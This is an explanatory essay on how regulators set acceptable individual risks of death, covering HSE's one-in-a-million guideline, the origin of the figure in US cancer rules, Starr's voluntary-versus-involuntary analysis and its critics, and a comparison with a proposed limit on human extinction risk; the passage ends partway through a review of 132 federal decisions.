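# How small a risk of death regulators accept, and how it compares with a proposed limit on extinction risk

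## What an individual risk of death measures

Agencies that regulate hazards such as chemicals and industrial plants often estimate the chance that a hazard will kill any one person. Many of them treat a chance of one in a million, or 10^-6, as small enough to leave alone, and a chance somewhere between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand as too high. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, including risks to the public. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets one in a million per year as the guideline below which a risk of death generally counts as insignificant. In the United States, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts its analysis from one in a million, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally applied the same figure to carcinogens in food.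 Many other regulators use one in a million per year, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests this is because most of them seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries.

*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Bruce Tonn, 2009) derives an acceptable risk of human extinction from three obligations to future generations. The result is 10^-20 or lower, which is one in a hundred billion billion. This is one scholar's proposal, and no agency applies it. The regulators' figure of one in a million (10^-6) is a hundred trillion times larger, but it is the chance that one person dies rather than everyone. Any comparison also has to account for what the regulators' figure measures, which varies between agencies.

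Individual risk is the probability that a hazard kills one specified or typical person, over a stated period or in a stated event. For familiar hazards it is easy to calculate. In *A Review of the Record* (1986), John Morrall divided the number of deaths from a hazard in a year by the number of people exposed to it. For rare accidents there may be no deaths to count, so analysts estimate the risk from component failure rates, experience abroad and expert judgement. HSE admits that these estimates have large margins of error.

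Since everyone dies of something, the lifetime risk of dying is, in Morrall's phrase, "one in one", and no regulation can lower it. A hazard adds a risk of premature death, meaning death earlier than the person would otherwise have died. An individual risk doesn't measure how much earlier, so a death at 8 counts the same as a death at 88.

### Per year, per lifetime or per event

A risk of death has no definite size until someone states the period. Suppose a person faces the same yearly risk p for n years. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p)^n, so the risk over the whole period is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small this is very nearly n times p. Risk analysts often assume a lifetime of 70 years, which gives two quite different meanings for one in a million:

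- One in a million per lifetime is 10^-6 ÷ 70, or about 1.4 × 10^-8 per year: one in 70 million.
- One in a million per year is 10^-6 × 70, or about 7 × 10^-5 per lifetime: one in 14,000.

Two regulators who both say "one in a million" can therefore differ seventyfold, and some do. HSE states its guideline per year. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* gives per-lifetime figures for Superfund, EPA's programme for cleaning up contaminated land, ranging from one in a million to one in 10,000. Over a 70-year lifetime, the risk HSE calls "insignificant" falls near the top of that range. The 70-year figure is only a convention. NCHS, the US National Center for Health Statistics, put American life expectancy at 79.0 years in 2024, which would make the gap seventy-ninefold.

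For activities that people do from time to time, a risk per event is often more useful. Its usual unit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced around 1980. HSE's 2001 tables give a risk of death of 1 in 116,000 per hang-gliding flight (8.6 micromorts) and 1 in 200,000 per scuba dive (5 micromorts). Converting a risk per event to a risk per year requires knowing how often people do the activity. HSE assumed that each hang-glider pilot makes 50 flights a year, which gives 430 micromorts a year. Morrall's figure for American pilots, from some fifteen years earlier, happens to be the same.

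The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of risks. In Morrall's data, mining killed 550 of every million miners a year and swimming killed 22 of every million swimmers, which makes mining 25 times as dangerous per person. But Morrall also assumed that a miner works 2,000 hours a year and a swimmer spends 10 hours in the water. On those assumptions, swimming is about eight times as dangerous per hour.

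Travel risks usually come per mile. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads, or one micromort for every 91 miles that a vehicle travels. In Great Britain the rate for 2024 in *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* was 4.7 per billion vehicle miles, or one micromort every 213 miles. (Both counts include pedestrians and others outside the vehicle, so neither is exactly the driver's own risk.)

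### Whose risk, of what, and how cautiously estimated

Suppose a factory exposes 100 neighbours to a one in 10,000 risk of death each year, and nobody else in a town of 100,000 to any risk. The average risk across the town is one in ten million a year, a tenth of HSE's guideline, but the neighbours' risk is 100 times the guideline. Whether the factory meets the guideline therefore depends on whose risk the regulator calculates.

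Many limits therefore apply to the most exposed person, who may be real or hypothetical. EPA's Superfund range is for people with maximal exposure. HSE generally works with hypothetical persons, and for a nuclear site it constructs several, such as a child who never leaves the nearest house or someone who eats the greatest plausible quantity of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges. There may be no one who lives like this. Using hypothetical persons lets a regulator set controls before anyone is exposed. It also prevents an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing the workers every few months so that no single worker faces the danger for long.

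Published statistics often give average risks, which can mislead. HSE put the yearly risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide at 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over the whole British population. That is below one in a million, but HSE continued to enforce gas safety firmly because some landlords skipped the annual checks and exposed their tenants, often young people, to a much higher risk than average.

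Stated risks also differ in the harm they measure. Limits on carcinogens often refer to the chance of developing cancer, and not every cancer kills. If half the people who develop a certain cancer survive it, a one-in-a-million chance of the disease is a one-in-two-million chance of death. When HSE advises on new housing near chemical plants, it calculates the chance that a hypothetical resident receives a "dangerous dose, or worse", and not everyone who received such a dose would die. Accident statistics, by contrast, can understate the risk of death. HSE notes that they often cover only immediate deaths and leave out injuries and deaths that come later.

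Estimates of individual risk also differ in how cautious they are. The death rate from lightning comes from counting deaths, but a calculated cancer risk from a trace of some chemical is usually less certain, since the analyst may have had to extrapolate from animals on high doses to people on very low ones, and to choose a pessimistic assumption at several steps. The Open University's *Communicating risk* warns that a one-in-a-million estimate of this kind is an upper bound, and that the true risk is probably much lower and could be zero. Morrall found the same habit in US rulemaking. Where an agency had a range of estimates and relied on the highest, Morrall substituted a middle or more reliable one, and still thought that many of the resulting figures were too high, especially for cancer. A limit of one in a million on a cautious upper bound is therefore a good deal stricter than the same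 limit on a counted death rate.

### The scale of everyday risks

Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, counted 3,094,593 US deaths in 2025, using provisional data. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died in road crashes that year, and the National Weather Service's *Summary of Natural Hazard Statistics for 2025 in the United States* (2026) lists 20 deaths from lightning. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the population at 341.8 million. Dividing deaths by population gives the yearly risks below, with the two meanings of one in a million added for comparison.

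| Yearly risk of death, United States, 2025 | Micromorts per year | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| All causes, age 85 and over | 127,875 | 8 |
| All causes, age 65–74 | 17,430 | 57 |
| All causes, whole population | 9,054 | 110 |
| All causes, age 35–44 | 2,044 | 490 |
| All causes, age 15–24 | 616 | 1,600 |
| All causes, age 5–14 | 140 | 7,100 |
| Road crashes, whole population | 107 | 9,300 |
| *One in a million per year* | 1 | 1 million |
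| Lightning, whole population | 0.06 | 17 million |
| *One in a million per 70-year lifetime* | 0.014 | 70 million |

The rows for all causes show background mortality, the death rate people already face. It averages about 25 micromorts a day across all ages, so a hazard that adds a one-in-a-million risk of death per year adds roughly the risk the average American already faces in an hour. Background mortality varies widely with age. One extra micromort a year raises the annual risk of death by 0.7% for a child between 5 and 14, and by less than 0.001% for a person over 85.

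The shortcut of multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years doesn't work for the rates at the top of the table. Ten years at the rate for people over 85 would give an impossible risk of 128%, while the full formula gives about 75%. The shortcut is still accurate enough for road deaths. If the 2025 rate of one in 9,300 a year lasted for 70 years, about one American in 130 would die in a crash, though the yearly figure makes the same risk sound more remote.

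An American's yearly risk of being killed by lightning is now about one in 17 million, far below the one in a million that people often use lightning to illustrate. In 1979, by Morrall's figures, lightning killed 110 Americans, or one in two million. It killed 20 in 2025, which matches the yearly average for the past decade reported in WLRN's *Florida takes the lead in lightning fatalities across the country this year* (2026). A hazard that just meets a limit of one in a million per year is therefore about 17 times as dangerous to an American as lightning, while one that just meets the same limit per lifetime is about a quarter as dangerous.

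### Acceptable, tolerable and de minimis; local, regional and global

Regulators have separate terms for judging which risks people should put up with, which none of these figures can settle. An acceptable risk is one that people would take, or let others impose on them, without reservation. A tolerable risk is one that people live with for the sake of some benefit, on condition that somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. HSE says explicitly that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". A de minimis risk is one that a regulator treats as too small to regulate, after the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

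Hazards also differ in how many people they can reach. A local hazard, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate, threatens a site and its neighbours. A regional hazard, such as a large dam that might fail, threatens a river basin or a country. HSE cautions that its criteria for accidents at industrial sites may not be valid for such a dam. A global hazard threatens all of humanity, and Tonn's limit of 10^-20 applies only to hazards that could kill everyone.

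The same individual risk can mean very different numbers of deaths, depending on how many people are exposed. If everyone exposed to a hazard faces a yearly risk of one in a million, the expected number of deaths is one in a thousand years among 1,000 people living near a site, about 340 a year in a country with the population of the United States, and about 8,000 a year in a world of eight billion. These are averages over time, and they are the same whether the deaths come one by one or all together. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everybody on Earth therefore gives each person that same individual risk, which is HSE's guideline for a risk that hardly matters.

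## Why imposed risks are held to a stricter standard than chosen ones

A regular hang-glider pilot runs a yearly risk of death 430 times HSE's guideline, and nobody expects the sport to meet it. A factory that put its neighbours at the same risk would face serious consequences. The usual explanation is that the pilot's risk is voluntary and the neighbours' is involuntary. A risk is voluntary if the person who bears it chose the activity that creates it, and involuntary if someone else imposed it.

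### Starr's attempt to measure the difference

Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) is the best-known attempt to quantify this difference. Starr, a nuclear energy expert who was then dean of engineering at UCLA, wanted a way to decide how much risk from a technology was acceptable. He assumed that society arrives at an acceptable balance between benefits and accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can use accident statistics to work out what people accept without asking them. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference.

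Starr measured the risk of each activity in deaths per person per hour of exposure, and its benefit in dollars per person per year. The benefit was what participants spent on the activity if it was voluntary, and an estimate of what it added to a person's income if it was involuntary. Starr then plotted risk against benefit, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities.

From the gap between the two curves, Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit, a figure that writers on AI policy still cite. Along each curve, the accepted risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by eight. Together, these results imply that an imposed activity has to bring ten times the benefit of a chosen one before people accept the same risk from it,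 since ten cubed is a thousand.

Starr also proposed the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks. As driving became safer, more Americans took it up, until nearly everyone travelled by car and the risk levelled off slightly below the rate of death from disease. Starr thought this probably represented "a true societal judgment on the acceptability of risk". The yardstick is a generous one. A thousandth of today's American background mortality, most of which is disease, would be about nine in a million per year for somebody exposed day and night, or nine times HSE's guideline. (Starr did not propose this as a limit.)

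### What happened when others checked the numbers

Starr presented the analysis as approximate and exploratory, but others sometimes treated its results as laws of behaviour. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalysed the same data to test whether they justified that treatment.

Part of the evidence for the cube law was that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their hourly wage. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work, and only a small part for the danger. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour, their estimate of the pay for basic services in coal mining in 1967, and found that risk rose roughly in proportion to what was left. Without the subtraction, risk appears to rise much faster than pay. If the risk doubles and the pay for danger doubles with it, from 20 to 40 cents an hour, the total wage rises only 9%, from $2.20 to $2.40. Connoly and Mazur (1971),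 whom Otway and Cohen cite, added other mining industries and several states, and found no good evidence of any relationship.

The curves for other activities did no better. When Otway and Cohen fitted the voluntary activities by computer, risk rose as the 1.8 power of benefit. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the last point arbitrarily, because natural hazards have no benefit. Without it, risk rose as roughly the sixth power of benefit. Curves with such different slopes must cross, so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risks. With these fitted powers, doubling the benefit changes the ratio by a factor of about 18.

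Otway and Cohen did not offer these powers as better laws, because moving a single data point could change them greatly. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, on the assumption that national income would fall by nearly a quarter without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utilities instead and got about $100. Under the cube law, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in risk, so this choice of method could move electric power from the involuntary curve to the voluntary one.

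The factor of 1,000 is therefore not a reliable measurement. Otway and Cohen accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk play an important part in whether people accept it, but they doubted that anyone could get a ratio from Starr's data. They also did not think that Starr had established the disease yardstick. Participation in car travel rose about sevenfold over a period when real disposable income per person rose about fourfold, so people may have bought cars because they could now afford them.

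They also had broader doubts about revealed preference. It assumes that past choices are a guide to future ones, although technology keeps changing society. It also assumes that people knew what risks they were accepting. Accident records measure actual risks, but people act on the risks they perceive, and often for reasons such as prestige that have little to do with safety. Finally, it assumes that whatever society tolerates is acceptable to it. This is especially hard to accept for imposed risks, since people may put up with a polluting factory only because they have no power to stop it.

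### Asking people directly

The alternative is to ask people what they would accept, which gives an expressed preference. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues surveyed 76 people, who were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their spouses. They asked about 30 activities and technologies, from skiing and smoking to pesticides and nuclear power.

One group ranked all 30 activities by the risk of death, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. The other group did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then judged whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gave the acceptable level, so a risk that scored 50 and was judged five times too high had an acceptable level of 10. Finally, the respondents rated each activity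 on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary the risk was, how well people could control it and how much dread it caused.

Half of the survey's judgements were that a risk was too high, and only a tenth were that it could be higher. This counts against Starr's premise that society has already found an acceptable balance. The survey gave some support to the idea that people accept more risk for more benefit, but the correlation was modest (0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other). Voluntariness had almost no correlation with perceived risk (0.08). It was closely related to other traits, as the risks people rated as involuntary also tended to be new, uncontrollable and poorly understood. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, concluded that Starr had overstated the role of voluntariness, and that familiarity, control, fairness and the potential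 for catastrophe also affect what people accept.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online with 75 Americans. The ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed, but respondents now judged a risk too high in only 26% of cases, and the correlation between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Involuntariness now predicted higher perceived risk after controlling for the other eight traits. Yet skiing, which respondents rated the most voluntary of the 30 activities, had one of the two lowest acceptable levels of risk. This is the opposite of what Starr's theory predicts, though it may be due to chance in such a small sample.

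The expressed-preference method has its own assumptions: that people hold views on such questions before anyone asks, can put numbers on them, and would stand by them if they had to give something up for safety. The instructions given to respondents described the task as "difficult, if not impossible". Neither survey could have detected a thousandfold difference. The highest average risk score in 1978 was 250, only 25 times the minimum.

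There is fairly good evidence that people treat imposed risks differently from chosen ones, but no trustworthy figure for the size of the difference. Whether regulators ought to be stricter about imposed risks is a moral question, and even a precise figure would only describe what people put up with.

### The moral argument

The case for a stricter standard rests on four claims:

1. Anyone who imposes a risk of death on another person owes that person a justification.
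2. The person's consent can supply it, provided that the person understood the risk and could have refused.
3. A fair share of the benefit can also supply it, even without consent.
4. If the person has neither consented nor received a fair share, only a very small risk is permissible.

Under much of cost–benefit analysis, imposed risks face no stricter standard than chosen ones. A risk is justified if its total benefits exceed its total costs, no matter who gets the benefits or bears the costs. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, appeals to the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. A hang-glider pilot both takes the risk and gets the pleasure, but when a factory owner saves money on safety, the owner keeps the savings and the neighbours may die. Keating also argues that avoiding harm has priority over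 providing benefits, and compares the cost–benefit standard with two others, one requiring enough precaution to make an activity safe and the other requiring as much as is feasible.

A stricter standard for imposed risks can lead to more deaths overall, though, because money that saves one person from an imposed risk might have saved several from risks they chose. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) discusses a question raised by the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi, which is whether officials overreact to unlikely but conspicuous dangers, such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. This trade-off is a strong objection to the stricter standard for anyone who cares only about the number of early deaths. People who accept the separateness of persons can reply that smokers have a weaker complaint than people whom a factory poisons, but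 that reply gets less convincing as the difference in deaths grows.

The last claim in the list does not follow from the others. If an imposed risk needs a justification, and consent and benefit are the only ones available, then no imposed risk would be permissible without one of them. The argument also needs the premise that some risks are too small to give anyone a serious complaint. This premise is plausible, but it does not specify how small a risk must be.

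### Fair exchanges of risk

Nobody could live by a rule that forbade imposing any risk on others without their consent. A ten-mile drive in the United States has about a one in nine million chance of ending in someone's death, and the driver can't ask everyone on the route for permission. Lighting a fire or going out with a cold also puts other people at some risk.

Exempting tiny risks does not fully solve the problem. Road crashes killed about one American in 9,300 in 2025. If that risk is divided equally among more than 200 million drivers, each driver imposes a risk of less than one in a trillion on any one person. If every driver's contribution is too small to count, nobody has to justify the total risk, which is more than 100 times what HSE regards as insignificant.

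The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a different solution in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He begins with a right not to be put at risk by other people, then asks what can override it. It is not enough for total benefits to outweigh total risks, because some people could then bear all the risk for the advantage of others. Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since any one person could then veto almost anything. Hansson concludes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

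Drivers, for example, put one another at risk, and they all gain from being able to travel. The risks exchanged need not be of the same kind. A person may live with the danger from a neighbour's workshop while the neighbour lives with the danger from that person's car. But each person must benefit overall, and the terms must be fair, so no one should bear most of the danger in return for a token benefit.

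This explains why ordinary life is permissible without making every imposed risk permissible. It does not produce a number, because the acceptable risk depends on what the person gets in return. It can also be hard to decide what the system of exchange includes. If it includes everything a modern economy provides, almost everyone gains from it, and a company could defend nearly any hazard by pointing to hospitals and cheap food. If it includes only the hazard in question, many useful activities will fail the test. Hansson's fairness requirement helps, but applying it takes judgement.

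### Four hard cases

The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* reports that American workers who face a yearly accident risk of one in 100,000 earn about $61 a year more because of it, on average. Many economists treat this as the price at which workers agree to the risk, but an average across the labour market is poor evidence about someone who can't afford to turn down a job in a town with one large employer. More dangerous jobs don't always pay more, either. In the mining data that Otway and Cohen examined, the smaller coal mines generally had more accidents and lower wages. Workers do give a kind of consent, and they get a wage that a factory's neighbours don't. That is some reason for the separate limits that British regulators set for workers and the public, but a poor reason for leaving workers' safety to the market.

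A tenant may knowingly move near a chemical plant because the rent is low. The low rent is some compensation, but it is weak evidence of consent if the tenant could afford nowhere else. *Risky Business* discusses the proposal to make imposed risks voluntary by creating a market in them, and points out that the market can't work until someone settles who holds the right. If the tenant has a right to clean air, the plant must pay whatever the tenant will accept. If the plant has a right to pollute, the tenant must pay it to stop, and a poor tenant can offer very little. The same risk can have two very different prices, and each would count as the result of a voluntary bargain.

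Driving is only partly voluntary. Drivers don't choose the risk from drunk drivers, and commuters with no bus service have little choice about driving. Starr put motor vehicles on the involuntary curve, while Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents rated them 3.04 on a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), somewhat on the voluntary side. On Hansson's account, which label is right matters less, because most drivers both impose the risk and benefit from the system. Elderly pedestrians who never drive have a stronger complaint, though the benefits they get from deliveries and ambulances partly offset it.

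Children can't consent to risks in the relevant sense, so their parents decide for them. This works well enough for a vaccination, because the child gets much of the benefit. It works less well when parents choose a home beside a chemical plant because the rent is low, and it doesn't work at all when the plant is built after the family moves in and sells its products elsewhere. In that last case, the child has neither agreed to the risk nor received a fair share of the benefits, so the risk can be justified only if it is very small.

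## Where one in a million came from and how US agencies use it

The usual American limit on an imposed risk is a one-in-a-million chance of developing cancer over a lifetime. The figure began as an assumption in a 1961 paper on testing chemicals in mice. The other American limits described below are also lifetime risks of developing cancer.

### A risk too small to observe

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bars any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The next year, traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller turned up in cranberries shortly before Thanksgiving, and the health secretary advised Americans not to buy them. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly 1991) reports that the panic nearly destroyed the cranberry industry, and that the health department then asked the National Cancer Institute for help deciding which carcinogens were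 safe and at what levels.

The biostatistician Nathan Mantel and a colleague wrote the institute's reply, *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (Mantel and Bryan, 1961), which argued that no experiment can prove absolute safety. Even if none of 100 mice develops a tumour, the true risk could be as high as 4.5%, because at that risk there is a 1% chance that all 100 stay free of tumours. To show directly that a risk is below one in 100 million, a laboratory would need to test about 460 million mice and find no tumours.

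Mantel and Bryan therefore suggested choosing a tiny risk to count as "virtual safety" and calculating the dose that would produce that risk. They used one in 100 million and said the choice was arbitrary. Kelly reports that when someone later asked Mantel where the number came from, he said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

Suppose that 10 out of 100 mice develop tumours at some dose. The calculation then runs as follows:

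1. Find the highest true risk that is consistent with this result, at a 99% level of assurance. It is 19.2%.
2. Express both risks as positions on a normal curve. A risk of 19.2% lies 0.871 standard deviations below the mean, and one in 100 million lies 5.612 below it, so the gap is 4.741.
3. Assume that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk down by one standard deviation. Closing the gap takes 4.741 tenfold cuts, and 10^4.741 is about 55,000, so the "safe" dose is 1/55,000 of the dose tested.

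The assumption in the third step was meant to be cautious. In experiments with ordinary poisons, a tenfold cut in the dose typically moves the risk by 10 standard deviations or more. But nobody can check the assumption at very low doses, because there are too few tumours to count.

The method also gives manufacturers a reason to run larger experiments. If none of 10 mice develops a tumour, the "safe" dose is 1/190,000 of the dose tested, but if none of 1,000 does, it is 1/1,000.

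### From one in 100 million to one in a million

FDA needed a number because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow faster. In the 1960s Congress relaxed the Delaney Clause for animal drugs, so that farmers could use a carcinogenic drug if an approved test found "no residue" in the meat. But every test has a detection limit, and any residue below that limit counts as "no residue."

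*When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks 2019), a memoir by a former FDA scientist, calls the limit of detection "a de facto safety standard". Under this standard, FDA might allow more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one because the potent one was harder to detect. Better instruments also made the standard stricter even though the danger had not changed. By 1972, instruments could detect aflatoxin, a carcinogen that moulds produce in peanuts and other crops, at a tenth of the amount that FDA allowed. Enforcing the limit of detection would have meant throwing away a large part of some harvests.

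FDA's proposal in the Federal Register (1973) would have required tests sensitive enough to detect drug residue at the dose that Mantel and Bryan's method gives for a suitably small risk. FDA gave one in 100 million as an example and called the resulting level "arbitrary but conservative". The proposal also let FDA accept a calculated risk ten times higher if farmers used a drug on no more than 10% of the animals they sold, because FDA could then assume that a consumer had at most a 10% chance of constant exposure to the residue.

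In its final rule of 1977, FDA raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* quotes the reasons FDA gave in a 1979 notice. The agency thought one in 100 million was "unduly limiting" and did little for public health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer, so that farmers and food companies could keep using the products Congress had allowed. FDA found it hard to choose between one in a million and one in 10,000, and took the more cautious figure. Rodricks credits one in a million to Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's general counsel, and describes it as a policy choice rather than a scientific one.

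For comparison, the 1977 rule put the average risk of dying in a car accident at about one in 4,000 a year. Over 70 years, that is about one in 58, some 17,000 times the drug limit. The printed figures differ only 250-fold because the car figure is annual and the drug limit covers a lifetime.

The dose that a risk limit permits depends on how the risk is calculated. In the example of the 100 mice, Mantel and Bryan's method puts the dose for one in a million at 1/7,600 of the dose tested. That is only about seven times the dose for one in 100 million, although the permitted risk is a hundred times higher. By 1979 FDA had also replaced their curve with a straight line, on which a tenfold cut in the dose cuts the risk tenfold. Rodricks explains that several publications had shown that the older method could underestimate risks at low doses. Cutting the risk from 19.2% to one in a million along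 a straight line requires a dose 192,000 times lower than the one tested. For this experiment, the limit of one in a million with the straight line therefore permits a dose about 3.5 times lower than the limit of one in 100 million did with the curve.

### Kelly's search for the origin

FDA did not complete the rule until the end of 1987, and by then other agencies had been using one in a million for years. In 1991 Kelly, a toxicology consultant, telephoned officials and other experts to find out where the figure came from. None of the officials at agencies that used it knew its basis or could supply a document explaining it. One thought it came from the chance of being struck by lightning. Another had assumed people chose it because it "sounded like such a nice phrase". One federal official told Kelly not to ask such questions.

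The answers show that agencies had adopted the number without knowing the reasons for it. Reasons did exist, since FDA had published some in 1979, and Kelly's own search led back to FDA and to Mantel and Bryan. Kelly also reports that there was almost no public debate and that FDA received only two comments, but FDA's 1979 notice refers to "many comments" arguing that one in 100 million was unnecessarily strict.

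Kelly's more important criticism is that the number's meaning changed. FDA had used one in a million as a level of "essentially zero" risk, below which a residue needed no further attention. Other regulators later treated it as the highest risk anyone should have to accept. Kelly compares this to treating a car moving at less than one mile an hour as effectively stationary, and then making one mile an hour the speed limit.

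The number of people exposed also changed. Sadowitz and Graham (1995), in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks*, note that FDA was protecting 200 million consumers of meat, whereas some EPA offices applied the same figure to one hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure. At that risk, 200 million people would develop about three cancers a year, while 1,000 people living around a waste site would develop one in about 70,000 years. A regulator who counts cancers would consider EPA's use of the figure far stricter, while one who thinks each person has a separate claim to protection would consider the two uses equally strict.

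### The courts and Congress

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, proposed in 1977 to reduce exposure to carcinogens to the lowest feasible level. Industry objected. In 1980, in a case about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA must first show that a risk is "significant". Justice Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might consider a lifetime cancer risk of one in 1,000 significant but could not think the same of one in a billion, and he offered no view on the millionfold range between them.

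OSHA has generally used one in 1,000 as its threshold for a significant risk. Spread over a 45-year working life, this is about 22 in a million a year. According to Sadowitz and Graham, labour groups worried that OSHA and some industry lawyers had come to treat anything below one in 1,000 as negligible, although Stevens had not said it was. In practice, the Court's example of a serious risk became the minimum for action. The opposite happened to one in a million, FDA's figure for a trivial risk, which became a maximum elsewhere.

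Even so, OSHA has often left workers with risks higher than one in 1,000, because it also has to consider what employers can feasibly achieve. The National Academies Press' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* lists the risks that remained at the exposure limits OSHA revised in the 1980s as about 8 in 1,000 for arsenic, 5 to 16 in 1,000 for benzene and 39 in 1,000 for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in making plastics. By comparison, the average risk of dying from any work-related cause over 45 years in a private company with more than ten employees was 2.9 in 1,000.

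The Clean Air Act of 1970 told EPA to protect the public from hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". Taken literally, this might forbid all emissions of any carcinogen that has no safe dose. In 1987 a federal appeals court considered the problem in a case about vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC. EPA took the ruling to mean that it had to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of source. Fischhoff (1994) explains in *Acceptable Risk* that the court barred the agency from considering cost or feasibility when setting that level. EPA reviewed the risks people face and the standards other bodies used, and reported that "No fixed level of risk could be identified as acceptable in all cases".

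It still had to choose something. EPA's rules on benzene in 1989 used two numbers:

- The most exposed person should generally face a lifetime risk no higher than about one in 10,000, whatever the cost of achieving this.
- As many people as possible should face a risk no higher than one in a million, taking cost, feasibility and scientific uncertainty into account.

The first number is a presumption, and EPA has repeatedly refused to treat any figure as a limit in all circumstances. The second is a goal that EPA can give up if meeting it would cost too much.

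Congress put one in a million into the Clean Air Act in 1990, but only to determine which sources of pollution need further review. Factories must first install the best pollution controls that their industry can achieve. If the most exposed person's risk is still above one in a million, EPA has to consider a further standard. Earlier bills would have used a number to set the emission standards themselves, according to *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992).

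The rules for Superfund sites developed separately. EPA's 1986 manual called for clean-ups that left a risk between one in 10,000 and one in ten million. The revised regulations of 1990 narrowed the range to between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and made one in a million the "point of departure" for choosing a target. Kelly quotes an EPA lawyer who helped to draft them as saying that a single strict figure would have ruled out too many remedies. In 1991 EPA told its staff not to clean up sites already within the range unless they had a good reason.

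These programmes, with a few others that Sadowitz and Graham describe, stood as follows in the mid-1990s:

| Programme | Lifetime cancer risk | How the agency used it |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, radon in homes | 1 in 100 | Recommends action by the householder |
| OSHA, workplace chemicals | 1 in 1,000 | Mark of a significant risk |
| EPA, hazardous air pollutants | 1 in 10,000 | Presumptive ceiling for the most exposed person |
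| EPA, hazardous air pollutants | 1 in 1,000,000 | Aim for as many people as possible |
| EPA, Superfund sites | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Acceptable range after clean-up |
| California, Proposition 65 | 1 in 100,000 | Highest level of "no significant risk" |
| FDA, animal drugs in meat | 1 in 1,000,000 | Highest risk that counts as no residue |

The strictest and most lenient figures in the table differ by a factor of 10,000. EPA may tolerate more risk from radon partly because radon seeps into houses from the ground and no company imposes it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has separate safety goals for power plants, allowed the public a risk of about one in 1,000 from radiation, ten times EPA's ceiling for air pollutants.

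### When the law allows an agency to ignore a risk

An agency can treat a risk as de minimis only if the law allows it. In 1979 a federal appeals court said that FDA could generally ignore de minimis risks unless Congress had directed otherwise, but it gave no figure. During the 1980s FDA tried to approve colour additives with a cancer risk below one in a million. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the court held that the Delaney Clause did not allow this, because Congress had intended zero risk.

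EPA faced the same obstacle with pesticides. In 1988 it announced that it would generally treat a risk of one in a million or less as negligible, even in processed foods covered by the Delaney Clause. This was sensible because many older pesticides stayed on the market only because manufacturers had never adequately tested them for cancer. Meanwhile, the clause kept out newer pesticides that posed a small but known risk and might have replaced more dangerous ones. But an appeals court rejected the policy in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), and Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause four years later.

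These cases were about what Congress had allowed, not whether it is right to ignore a small risk. They also show why FDA could keep its number for animal drugs. For those drugs, Congress had required "no residue" under a test that FDA approved, so the agency could define what "no residue" meant.

### What 132 decisions had in common

Agencies may follow a consistent standard without writing it down. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens to look for such a standard. They used the Federal Register and supporting documents to find the estimates that officials had before each decision. Where possible, they recorded the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the expected number of cancer deaths a year. They took the estimates at face value, including their cautious assumptions, because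 they wanted to know how officials responded to them.

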